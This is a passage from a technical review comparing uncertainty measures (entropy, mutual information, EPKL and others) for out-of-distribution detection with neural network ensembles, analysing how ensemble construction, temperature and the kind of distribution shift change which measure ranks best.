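| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.953 | 36.9% | 41.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.950 | 37.1% | 43.8% | 34.0% |

Total uncertainty has a higher AUROC than MI in seven of the eight pairings. In the eighth, KMNIST, MI leads by 0.0003, effectively a tie. The logit score beats MI in seven pairings and ties with it on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC is higher than that of total uncertainty in four pairings and lower in the other four. It misses fewer OOD images than total uncertainty in all four CIFAR-10 pairings, including the one with CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is slightly lower.

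These results suggest that the softmax removes useful information, but they do not show that the information is about disagreement. If every logit is positive, the formula for D can be rewritten as

D = M / (1 + (σ/μ)²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' logits. D therefore falls when the logits spread out, but also when their mean falls and the spread stays the same. A low logit for the predicted class is a sign of low confidence, and Raina notes that this logit alone is already a good OOD score in ordinary networks. Some of the advantage over MI may come from this. A comparison with the members' average logit would help to separate the two effects, but Raina does not include one.

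Xia and Bouganis also found an advantage for logits, using a score that does not measure disagreement. They averaged each member's energy, defined as −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.882 for total uncertainty. Even a single network scored by energy reached 0.886. However, energy did worse than entropy on the OOD dataset with similar ImageNet classes.

### Do clean benchmarks favour entropy?

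Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that entropy did well because their datasets contain little label noise. If few ID images are ambiguous, ambiguity rarely causes total uncertainty to rank an ID image above an OOD one.

A small calculation shows how few ambiguous images could change the result. AUROC is computed over pairs of ID and OOD images, so its value for a mixture of clear and ambiguous ID images is the average of its values for the two kinds, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.98 against clear ID images and 0.40 against ambiguous ones, and that MI has 0.95 and 0.90.

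| Share of ID images that are ambiguous | Total uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 50%, as in DirtyMNIST | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The two measures perform equally well when about 6% of the ID images are ambiguous. So even if total uncertainty does better on a carefully selected dataset, it may not do better in an application with many blurred or borderline cases.

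The exceptions in the 16-pairing study give this explanation some support. Tiny-ImageNet was the ID dataset in the one pairing where an epistemic measure did best. The deep ensembles classified only about 60% of its test images correctly, so many ID images probably had high entropy. The 2024 version also mentions two pairings where epistemic measures did best with dropout, and Tiny-ImageNet was the ID dataset in both. Images can be difficult without being ambiguous, but if the members are unsure about them, they lower the AUROC of total uncertainty just as ambiguous images do.

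Low noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. With deep ensembles, no epistemic measure ranked first in the other three pairings with Tiny-ImageNet as ID data. ImageNet photographs are not especially clean either. Many contain objects from several classes, and Xia and Bouganis's ensemble misclassified 16% of its ID test images, yet MI still did worse than total uncertainty on average. Clean ID data help entropy by keeping its scores low on ID images, but good detection also requires high scores on OOD images.

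### Unsure members leave little room for disagreement

Xia and Bouganis found that individual ensemble members made uncertain predictions on many OOD images, which gave these images high entropy but low MI. They also compared ID and OOD images with the same average member entropy. If disagreement between members carried extra information about unfamiliarity, MI should have been higher for the OOD images. It was slightly higher for photographs of textures, but for the other OOD images its distribution was very similar to that of the ID images.

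MI also varied much less than the average member entropy, partly because its maximum is lower. MI cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, which is 1.61 nats for five members, while the average member entropy can reach 5.30 nats with 200 classes. Total uncertainty therefore follows the average member entropy closely. Adding MI changed the mean AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.882.

These results also limit how far the toy model applies. In that model, the sum of entropy and disagreement is the best score when a shift raises both equally. If real shifts did this, total uncertainty would clearly do better than the average member entropy. On ImageNet it barely did, and with two of Schweighofer and colleagues' three architectures it did worse. Most of the benefit seems to come from the entropy of the individual members.

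If this explanation is right, MI should do better when unfamiliar images leave the members confident. The results on ImageNet-O fit this prediction, and so do two experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They attacked one member of each ensemble and kept only the images that this member classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

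- The fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in one step, made the attacked member less certain. Total uncertainty and the average member entropy detected these images best.
- Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, made the attacked member more certain of its wrong answers than it had been of the original images. Its own entropy was then worse than chance as a detector, and epistemic measures did best.

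Both experiments used the same datasets, networks and maximum change per pixel. The better measure changed with the attack's effect on the targeted member's confidence, as the explanation predicts. However, adversarial examples are an unusual kind of OOD data, because the attack targets one member directly and affects the others only as far as it transfers to them. In the same study, epistemic measures also did better on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

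### Are the estimates of disagreement too noisy?

An ensemble of five or ten members gives only a rough estimate of disagreement. When the members' predictions are close together, MI is roughly proportional to the variance of their probabilities. If these probabilities are normally distributed, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from M members is √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 6% for 500. This noise could make the MI ranking wrong for many images, even if their true disagreement would separate them well. The members' average entropy is usually less noisy because it is a simple mean.

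Raina's experiments make it unlikely that noise explains MI's poor results in general. With 500 members, sampling noise should be small, and the limit that the number of members places on MI is far above the limit set by the ten classes. Total uncertainty still led by 0.005 to 0.038 in the seven pairings it won.

The same may not hold for deep ensembles. Variational inference draws all its members from one bell-shaped distribution around a single solution, while independently trained networks can reach different solutions. Drawing more samples makes the estimate for that distribution more precise, but it does not add plausible networks that the distribution leaves out. A deep ensemble with many more members might give MI a larger advantage than 500 samples from one variational posterior.

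### MI can lead the epistemic measures and still lose

This is consistent with the comparisons in which MI beat the squared-difference and zero-one measures, because Hofman and colleagues compared only epistemic measures in those OOD tests. MI can detect OOD images better than the other two and still do worse than total uncertainty.

Other measures of disagreement share MI's main weakness. They are all zero when every member makes the same prediction, so none of them can flag an unfamiliar image that leaves all the members unsure in the same way.

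A different epistemic measure could still beat total uncertainty when the members do disagree. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the generalized Hartley measure beat MI by up to 0.065, which is more than the average gap of 0.048 between total uncertainty and MI on ImageNet. But the two figures come from different datasets and networks, so we can't tell from them whether the generalized Hartley measure would also beat entropy.

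## How does the way the ensemble is built change the ranking?

How an ensemble is built strongly affects how well it detects OOD images, but has a smaller, less documented effect on which measure does best. Some construction methods produce members that barely disagree, which leaves MI and EPKL with little signal. In a few published tests, changing only the construction method reverses the ranking of two measures, but most of these reversals involve AUROC differences of less than 0.03.

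### Independent networks and samples around one solution

Gillis and Trappenberg group ensembles by how their members are produced and by how much of the network varies between members. According to them, ensembles give the strongest uncertainty estimates when their members are separate and differ throughout the network, because only such members can reach truly different solutions.

A deep ensemble is the standard example, since its members are trained separately. On an unfamiliar image, the members can confidently predict different classes, which raises MI, EPKL and the zero-one measure together.

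Dropout members all come from one trained network. Suppose that dropout acts on the features just before the last layer, at rate r, and rescales the remaining features to keep the average unchanged. Across passes, the logit for class k then has variance

r/(1 − r) · Σⱼ (wₖⱼhⱼ)²,

where hⱼ is the value of feature j and wₖⱼ its weight. The user's choice of r therefore sets the amount of disagreement. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the variance nine times as large. The formula adds up the features one by one, so an apple that combines familiar features in an unusual way produces no extra disagreement.

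A Laplace approximation on the last layer can respond to unusual combinations of features. It draws the weights for class k from a Gaussian with covariance matrix Sₖ, so the logit for feature vector h has variance hᵀSₖh. This variance tends to be higher for rare combinations because the training images constrain the weights less for those combinations. Most of this advantage is lost if the approximation keeps only the diagonal of Sₖ, which leaves out how the weights vary together.

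SWAG fits its bell-shaped distribution to snapshots of the weights from late in training, and a variant that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared both with dropout and five-member deep ensembles. The networks outlined lung nodules, tumours and parts of the eye in medical images by classifying every pixel. MI averaged less than a fifth of the average member entropy for every construction, and the ratio was smaller for dropout and diagonal SWAG than for full SWAG and deep ensembles. Deep ensembles also detected OOD images best. Christensen and colleagues suggest that members from a single training run are too similar to represent all of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

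### BatchEnsemble members that are almost copies

BatchEnsemble trains its members together and lets them share most of their weights. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, member i uses

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and rᵢ and sᵢ are two short vectors that belong to that member. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four independent copies need 1,048,576, while four BatchEnsemble members need only 266,240.

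In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether such members differ enough to be useful. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, used SVHN as OOD data and repeated the experiment five times. They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between members. The last column of the table gives the calibration error on CIFAR-10, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

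| Construction | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on SVHN | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 0.893 | 0.034 |
| Dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 | 0.021 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 | 0.007 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.032 |

BatchEnsemble members disagreed with each other about 28 times less on SVHN than deep-ensemble members did, and BatchEnsemble detected SVHN no better than a single network. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the four members almost always chose the same class, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

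The AUROC column shows that construction affects detection, but it does not show how well MI works. The column includes a single network, which has no disagreement to measure, so it must use a score that can be computed from one prediction. BatchEnsemble's disagreement was tiny, but it was about five times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, so MI could still order the images fairly well.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the set of weights BatchEnsemble can reach has measure zero within the set that independent networks can reach. This is weak evidence that the members are similar, because a set of measure zero can contain points that are far apart, as a line in a plane does. The measured similarity is more convincing, but it may depend on scale. The original BatchEnsemble study used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75.

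Making the members' vectors more different at the start does not seem to help. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that starting with orthogonal vectors and penalising any later loss of orthogonality gave no benefit over starting with random signs.

### Several heads on one backbone

The members of a last-layer ensemble share even more of the network. The ensemble runs an image once through a frozen backbone and passes the features to several classification heads. If the backbone gives an apple almost the same features as a dog, no set of heads can separate the two.

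Plain linear heads also tend to become alike. Their training loss on fixed features is convex, so it has no separate valleys where different heads could settle. With a small penalty on large weights, there is a single best head, which all heads approach if they train long enough. Different starting weights therefore produce lasting disagreement only if training stops early.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) tests two remedies. Orthogonal heads are trained with a penalty that pushes the weight vectors of different heads towards right angles. Covariance heads each have a small extra layer, and the penalty discourages correlation between these layers' outputs. The table gives results for 32 heads on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The first figure in each cell is for near OOD (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and the second is for far OOD (SVHN,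 MNIST and textures). The margin is the variance-gated margin from the second section.

| Heads | MI | EPKL | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.812 / 0.858 | 0.817 / 0.870 | 0.785 / 0.831 |
| Extra layer, no penalty | 0.725 / 0.758 | 0.714 / 0.765 | 0.692 / 0.719 |
| Orthogonal | 0.843 / 0.892 | 0.842 / 0.893 | 0.833 / 0.885 |
| Covariance | 0.858 / 0.912 | 0.858 / 0.911 | 0.852 / 0.908 |

How the ensemble is built matters far more here than the choice between MI and EPKL. Replacing plain heads with covariance heads raises MI's far-OOD AUROC by 0.054, while the two measures differ by at most 0.012 in any row. The second row shows that the gain comes from the penalty, not the extra layer.

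The choice of heads also affects whether disagreement performs as well as ordinary confidence. The original network's highest class probability has AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.909. MI from plain heads is about 0.05 below both figures, while MI from covariance heads roughly matches them. Testing only plain heads would therefore make disagreement look clearly worse than confidence.

With plain heads, EPKL has a higher AUROC than MI but a worse FPR@95, at 100% compared with 90%. The margin's FPR@95 is also 100%. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that more than 5% of the OOD images tie at the lowest possible score, in which case any threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images also flags every ID image. Such ties can occur when all the heads are so confident that the software rounds their probabilities to the same values.

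More disagreement among ensemble members does not guarantee better detection. Gillis and Spadon also trained a small convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes and compared ten-member ensembles, with SVHN as the OOD data. The variance column gives the average variance of the members' predicted probabilities on ID images, in thousandths.

| Members | Variance | MI | EPKL | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
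| Orthogonal heads | 0.05 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
| Covariance heads | 9.3 | 0.605 | 0.591 | 0.640 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.723 |

The deep ensemble has about 400 times the variance of the orthogonal heads, but MI detects SVHN about equally well with both. Covariance heads also have far more variance than orthogonal heads, but they do worse. The table gives variance on ID images, where disagreement is unwanted in an OOD detector. A way of building the ensemble helps MI only if it raises disagreement more on unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Gillis and Spadon attribute the covariance heads' poor result to the weak features of this backbone, which had an ID accuracy of only about 81%. Even on the stronger ResNet-18, detection fell to 0.765 and 0.833 when they made the covariance penalty eight times as strong.

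### The number of members

With five members, the ln M limit on MI is 1.61 nats, far below the 6.91 that 1,000 classes would allow. This limit has the greatest effect on images where the members disagree most. Suppose each member assigns probability 1 to a single class, drawn at random from a set of candidates.

| Candidate classes | MI with unlimited members | Average MI with five members |
|---|---|---|
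| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.61 |

The average scores stay in the same order, but the last two images are now only 0.13 nats apart instead of 3.91. Five members are too few to show whether the predictions are spread over 20 classes or 1,000. This matters little if the members mostly give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images, as in the ImageNet study in the previous section, because MI then stays well below the limit.

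EPKL does not have this problem. For independently drawn members, its average value is (M − 1)/M times its value with unlimited members, because one in every M ordered pairs compares a member with itself and contributes zero. This factor is the same for every image, so changing M does not alter the order of the images' average values. The same applies to EPJS.

A small ensemble can still give a misleading EPKL score, because one overconfident member can dominate it. Suppose that, for one image, nine members of a ten-member, two-class ensemble give the second class a probability of 0.3 and the tenth gives it one in a million. EPKL is 0.35 nats, all of it from pairs that include the tenth member. If, for another image, five members give the second class 0.3 and the other five give it 0.7, EPKL is only 0.17 nats. MI reverses the ranking, at 0.03 nats for the first image and 0.08 for the second.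 EPKL is therefore erratic when the way the ensemble is built occasionally produces an extremely confident member, although a probability floor limits the effect. In a 50-member ensemble, a single such member would contribute only 0.08 nats.

Adding members helps only if the way the ensemble is built can make them differ from one another. When Gillis and Spadon increased the number of heads from 4 to 128 on MNIST, MI's near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.939 with orthogonal heads but barely changed with plain heads (0.924 to 0.923).

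### Temperature and calibration

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and practitioners choose T so that confidence matches accuracy. Scaling never changes the entropy ranking when there are two classes and only one prediction per image, but with several ensemble members it can change the ranking under some measures and not under others.

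For example, a two-member ensemble might classify two images into two classes. On image X, both members favour the first class, one by a logit difference of 12 and the other by 2. On image Y, the members favour opposite classes, each by a logit difference of 1.6.

| Measure | X, T = 1 | Y, T = 1 | X, T = 2 | Y, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| MI | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
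| EPKL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Squared difference | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 0.072 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reverses the order of X and Y for MI and EPKL, but not for total uncertainty or the squared-difference measure. At T = 1, the softmax removes most of the disagreement about X because both members give the first class a probability close to 1. At T = 2, the softmax preserves more of that disagreement, while the mild disagreement about Y shrinks.

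At very high temperatures, every prediction is close to uniform, and MI is approximately

(1/(2KT²)) Σₖ Var(zₖ − z̄),

where zₖ is a member's logit for class k, z̄ is the average of that member's logits, and the variance is taken over the members. MI then ranks images by how much the logits vary, which is close to the idea behind Raina's logit score. EPKL and the squared-difference measure give the same ranking in this limit.

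Ensembles built in different ways differ in calibration, so differences in their raw scores partly reflect differences in temperature. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble's calibration error was about five times the deep ensemble's. Rescaling only the mean prediction would change total uncertainty but not the disagreement among members. A fair comparison requires applying the temperature to each member and reporting how it was chosen.

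Better calibration does not necessarily mean better OOD detection. On a WideResNet-28-10 backbone, Gillis and Spadon found that MI's AUROC on SVHN was higher with covariance heads than with orthogonal heads (0.946 vs. 0.922), but calibration error was also slightly higher (0.034 vs. 0.029). On the small convolutional network, covariance heads improved calibration but made detection worse.

### Epistemic collapse

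In a short note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) proposed that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is not a generally useful OOD score because it depends on the models. He reasoned that a member ideal for recognising OOD images would give every class the same probability on them. If all members do so, MI is zero, as it was for the apple that left every member unsure. Training the members on examples of OOD data, as some detectors do, pushes them towards these uniform predictions. This could make MI useless for detection even though total uncertainty would work very well.

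*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) later described a second way for disagreement to disappear. Suppose each member is the average of k independent networks. If the networks' probabilities for a class have variance σ², the members' probabilities have variance σ²/k. When disagreement is small, MI is roughly proportional to this variance, so it also falls by roughly a factor of k. As k grows, the members converge on the same prediction and MI approaches zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

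When networks are averaged into a single member, MI no longer includes the disagreement between them. For example, in an ensemble of four networks, two might give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1. If each network is its own member, total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, made up of an average member entropy of 0.33 and an MI of 0.37. If we instead average the networks in two pairs, each with one network of each kind, both pairs predict 0.5. Total uncertainty is still 0.69, but all of it is now average member entropy, and MI is zero.

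This follows from the chain rule of information theory. The MI among all the networks equals the MI between the groups plus the average MI within the groups. Averaging each group discards the second term. If the groups are the same size, the mean over all the networks stays the same, so the total uncertainty of every image is unchanged.

Kirsch tested the effect on 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regrouping them from 24 members with one network each to two members with twelve networks each. This changes both the number of members and their size. If disagreement is small and the grouping is random, average MI is proportional to the number of members minus one, which gives the following values. The last column uses the sampling-noise formula from the previous section.

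| Members | Networks per member | Average MI, relative to 24 members | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 100% | 29% |
| 12 | 2 | 48% | 43% |
| 6 | 4 | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 12 | 4% | 141% |

The 23-fold fall from the first row to the last combines a 12-fold fall from averaging with a further fall of about 1.9-fold from having fewer members. The last column is more important for OOD detection, because extra noise can put many pairs of images in the wrong order, while a uniform fall in MI cannot. Separating the collapse of MI from the noise in estimating it would require an experiment with a fixed number of members.

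In the more speculative part of the theory, Kirsch suggests that an ordinary wide network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. The inner networks are unlikely to be independent, since they train together. If each member averages k inner networks whose predictions have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance between members is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which approaches ρσ² instead of zero as k grows. The theory therefore predicts a complete collapse only if the correlation is negligible.

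Experiments show that disagreement shrinks in larger networks. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found unexpectedly low epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks and warned that it harms OOD detection. They worked mainly with simple fully connected networks, but Kirsch reports similar effects in ResNets and vision transformers. This is surprising if we think of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the weights, because in a larger network the same data has to determine more weights.

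Lower MI did not always mean worse detection, however. When Kirsch widened fully connected networks, MI shrank but OOD detection improved slightly. Entropy remained the better score. This fits the distinction between a score's size and how it ranks inputs, so a low average MI alone does not show that MI can no longer detect OOD inputs.

Kirsch proposes extracting different sub-networks from a trained network and using them as members, which can recover some of the hidden disagreement. Christensen and colleagues tried a simpler correction for their segmentation models, multiplying MI by a constant before adding it to the average member entropy, but it did not help. The constant cannot change the ranking by MI alone, and it gives noise in MI more influence on the total.

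Collapse affects the choice between total uncertainty and MI more than the choice among epistemic measures. MI, EPKL and EPJS shrink together because they are nearly proportional when disagreement is small. Total uncertainty loses only its epistemic part and keeps the members' own entropy, which still helps detection.

### Better detection or a different order?

Most evidence about ensemble construction concerns how well ensembles detect OOD images. This includes the BatchEnsemble and segmentation results and the *probly* benchmark, in which Hofman and colleagues found that deep ensembles clearly beat a single network on far-OOD images with ImageNet as ID data. To show that construction changes the order of the measures, a study has to apply the same measures to at least two constructions on the same dataset pairing. The table lists the clearest reversals from studies that did this. The Gowal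 and Rebuffi backbones are WideResNet-28-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Study and data | First construction | Second construction |
|---|---|---|
| Gillis and Spadon, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Gowal backbone | Orthogonal heads: margin 0.891, MI 0.875 | Covariance heads: MI 0.919, margin 0.911 |
| Gillis and Spadon, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Rebuffi backbone | Orthogonal heads: margin 0.863, MI 0.836 | Covariance heads: MI 0.893, margin 0.885 |
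| Gillis and Spadon, five CIFAR-10 classes and SVHN | Orthogonal heads: EPKL 0.684, MI 0.679 | Deep ensemble: MI 0.672, EPKL 0.645 |
| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet and Places365 | Dropout: squared difference 0.744, zero-one 0.671 | Laplace: zero-one 0.780, squared difference 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Deep ensemble: MI 0.782, squared difference 0.781 | Dropout: squared difference 0.744, MI 0.729 |

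The first two rows are the cleanest evidence because they differ only in the heads. The margin ranks first of the three measures with orthogonal heads and last with covariance heads. EPKL is close to MI throughout, at 0.864 and 0.916 on the first backbone and 0.827 and 0.894 on the second. The reversal in the margin's rank does not occur on the standard backbone, where the margin is last with both kinds of head, or on any of the four backbones when CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset.

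The margin's formula suggests a reason. When the members agree and one class is clearly ahead, the gate in the formula is close to 1, and the margin reduces to one minus the highest mean probability, which is an ordinary confidence score. With similar heads, the first two rows may therefore compare confidence with disagreement, and confidence performs better. The small convolutional network's results fit this explanation. With orthogonal heads, the margin's AUROC on SVHN was 0.728, close to the 0.723 that a single network achieved with its highest class probability.

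The third row directly compares MI with EPKL. EPKL does slightly better than MI when the members barely differ and clearly worse in the deep ensemble. The approximation from the fourth section predicts that the two measures rank images similarly when disagreement is small and can rank them differently when it is large, but it does not predict which measure will do better.

The largest reversal is on Places365, with gaps of 0.073 in one direction and 0.048 in the other, but it is between second and third place, behind MI. In an appendix to their earlier paper, Hofman and colleagues added a measure based on spherical loss, which divides the probability of the true class by the length of the probability vector. MI beat that measure too on CIFAR-10, with dropout, deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation.

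The choice of measure can also change which construction looks best. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Hofman and colleagues obtained a higher AUROC from the deep ensemble than from the Laplace approximation with MI, but a lower one with the zero-one measure. A benchmark that scores every construction with the same formula can therefore favour the constructions that suit that formula.

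Segmentation provides weaker evidence about the order of MI and average member entropy. Christensen and colleagues compared how well each measure performed on the task theory recommends it for, which for MI is OOD detection. The recommended measure did better for most models and tasks. In image classification, by contrast, average member entropy usually beat MI. MI's relative advantage in OOD detection was greatest with deep ensembles, but a larger advantage with one construction does not by itself mean that the order of the two measures changed.

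No reversal in the table takes MI or EPKL from more than 0.01 ahead of another measure to more than 0.01 behind it. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of different measures with different constructions, and for one dataset pairing, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the generalized Hartley measure won with every construction.

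## How does the kind of shift change the ranking?

The kind of shift changes the ranking mainly through its effect on the individual ensemble members. Total uncertainty usually detects OOD inputs best when the members are unsure about them, while epistemic measures do better when the members are confident but disagree. According to Hofman and colleagues, how a shift separates ID from OOD inputs depends on whether it is semantic or covariate, near or far, and synthetic or natural.

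The table shows what typically happens under each kind of shift. M marks a measured result and C a conjecture.

| Kind of shift | Members' confidence | Disagreement | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes close to the known ones | Falls (M) | Rises little beyond what the lower confidence would predict (M) | Total uncertainty in most tests (M) |
| Distant images | Usually falls (M) | As above (M) | Total uncertainty in most tests (M) |
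| Distant tabular data | Rises (M) | Rises (M) | Epistemic (M) |
| Moderate corruption | Falls for some members (C) | Rises (M) | Epistemic, with deep ensembles (M) |
| Strongest corruption | Falls for all members (C) | Rises (M) | About equal, with deep ensembles (M) |
| Changed population | Stays the same (M, one climate study) | Rises (M) | Epistemic (C) |
| One-step adversarial attack | Falls for the attacked member (M) | Rises (C) | Total uncertainty (M) |
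| Multi-step adversarial attack | Rises for the attacked member (M) | Rises (M) | Epistemic (M) |

### New classes, near and far

On photographs of new classes, total uncertainty usually beats MI for both near and far OOD data, and its lead tends to be larger for far OOD. In Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet experiments, the lead was 0.018 on similar ImageNet classes and 0.091 on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. In Raina's experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data, it was 0.005 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.008 and 0.019 on the three more distant datasets. One possible reason for the larger lead is that a distant image fits none of the classes, so each member spreads its probability widely, which raises entropy without causing disagreement.

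*COOkeD* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. Its ensemble combines an ordinary image classifier with classifiers built on CLIP, a model of images and text. Entropy detected far OOD images better than the highest class probability did. Unlike the highest class probability, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the top class has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when the other half goes to one class and 1.79 nats when it is spread evenly over nine.

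Other kinds of ensemble have given the opposite result, with MI ahead. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as near OOD data, and describes MI as the more informative score for OOD detection. Average MI was 3.4 times as high on OOD images as on ID images for the paper's own ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, and 3.2 times as high for a deep ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues tested the same dataset pairing with ResNet-18 ensembles, and no epistemic measure came first. *GEM-FI* (2026) studied a single network with several weighted output heads, and MI showed the clearest separation in the score distributions, especially on far OOD data. Total uncertainty therefore does not always rank first on either near or far OOD data.

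### Distant inputs that make members more confident

A network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, explain why this happens in piecewise linear networks, which include many modern classifiers. Far from the training data, such a network behaves like a single linear function, so its logits can keep growing as the input moves further away. If one logit grows faster than the others, the softmax gives that class a probability close to 1. Pixel values have fixed limits, which restrict how far a photograph can move from the training data, but many measurements in tabular data have no such limits.

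*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found this overconfidence in ensembles of small, fully connected networks trained on tabular data. On Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, the average member entropy had an AUROC of 0.0, so it ranked practically every OOD record below every ID record. MI reached 0.80 and total uncertainty only 0.11. On Auto MPG, a dataset about cars, MI reached 1.0 and the average member entropy 0.01.

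Total uncertainty can fail in this way even when the members disagree. Suppose nine of ten members are certain that an OOD record belongs to one class, and the tenth is certain that it belongs to another. Total uncertainty and MI are then both 0.33 nats. Now suppose that for an ordinary ID record with noisy labels, half of the members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.65 and the other half give it 0.55. Total uncertainty is then 0.67 nats, about twice its value for the OOD record, while MI is only 0.005 nats.

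This is a much larger advantage for disagreement than any in the image benchmarks, but it is not reliable. On Abalone, MI's AUROC averaged 0.80, with a spread of 0.35. If that spread is a standard deviation, some runs must have fallen below chance. Perhaps all the members in those runs extrapolated in the same direction and so agreed with high confidence.

### Photographs with increasing corruption

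Schweighofer and colleagues tested graded covariate shift with CIFAR-10-C, which contains altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. They used its fifteen main corruptions, including types of noise, blur and weather, each at five levels of severity. They left out four extra corruptions intended for tuning.

The researchers tested how well each measure in their grid separated clean test images from corrupted ones, using their ten-member ResNet-18 ensembles. They computed the AUROC for each corruption and severity, averaged the results over the fifteen corruptions, and repeated the experiment five times. The epistemic measures did better than total uncertainty and the average member entropy at intermediate severities, but at the highest severity the best measures of each type performed equally well. The paper plots the AUROCs but doesn't list their values, so the size of the lead is harder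 to judge than the order.

A possible explanation is that moderate corruption degrades some members' predictions before others', while severe corruption makes all of their predictions uncertain. The following invented example has two members and two classes, dog and cat.

| Image | Members' probabilities of "dog" | Total uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but ambiguous | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
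| Moderately corrupted dog | 0.97, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Severely corrupted dog | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

Total uncertainty ranks the ambiguous clean image above the moderately corrupted dog, while MI correctly ranks the dog higher. Both measures rank the severely corrupted dog above the clean image. The researchers did not test this explanation. The gap could also have closed because both kinds of measure were approaching the best AUROC that the members' predictions allow.

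Whether the epistemic measures lead also depends on how the ensemble is built. With a Laplace approximation, total uncertainty and the average member entropy beat every epistemic measure at all five severities. With dropout, the best measures of each type perform about equally except at the highest severity. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that networks sampled from the Laplace approximation do not disagree strongly with the original network on OOD data. If so, these networks also rarely show the pattern in the second row of the table.

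In this experiment, a detector scores higher for flagging a corrupted image of a dog, but under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, flagging moderately corrupted images would count as false alarms.

### A changed population

Some covariate shifts make the inputs more extreme without visibly damaging them. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studied deep ensembles that forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a recurring climate pattern in the tropical Pacific. Under projected climate change, the variability of the input measurements changed substantially and the forecasts became less accurate. Epistemic uncertainty rose, but aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same.

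The study also found that the ensemble's advantage over its individual members grows with epistemic uncertainty. For the squared-difference measure, this relationship is exact:

average Brier loss of the members − Brier loss of the mean prediction = squared-difference measure.

The equation holds for every input, whatever the true class. When the members disagree more, averaging their predictions therefore helps more.

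These results suggest that an epistemic measure would detect the changed climate better than entropy. If the distribution of the average member entropy does not change, adding it to MI only adds noise, as in the toy model. This is still a conjecture, because a larger rise in a measure's average does not guarantee that it ranks individual inputs better. In Toure and Stephens' hospital data, for example, the measure whose average rose most had the lowest AUROC.

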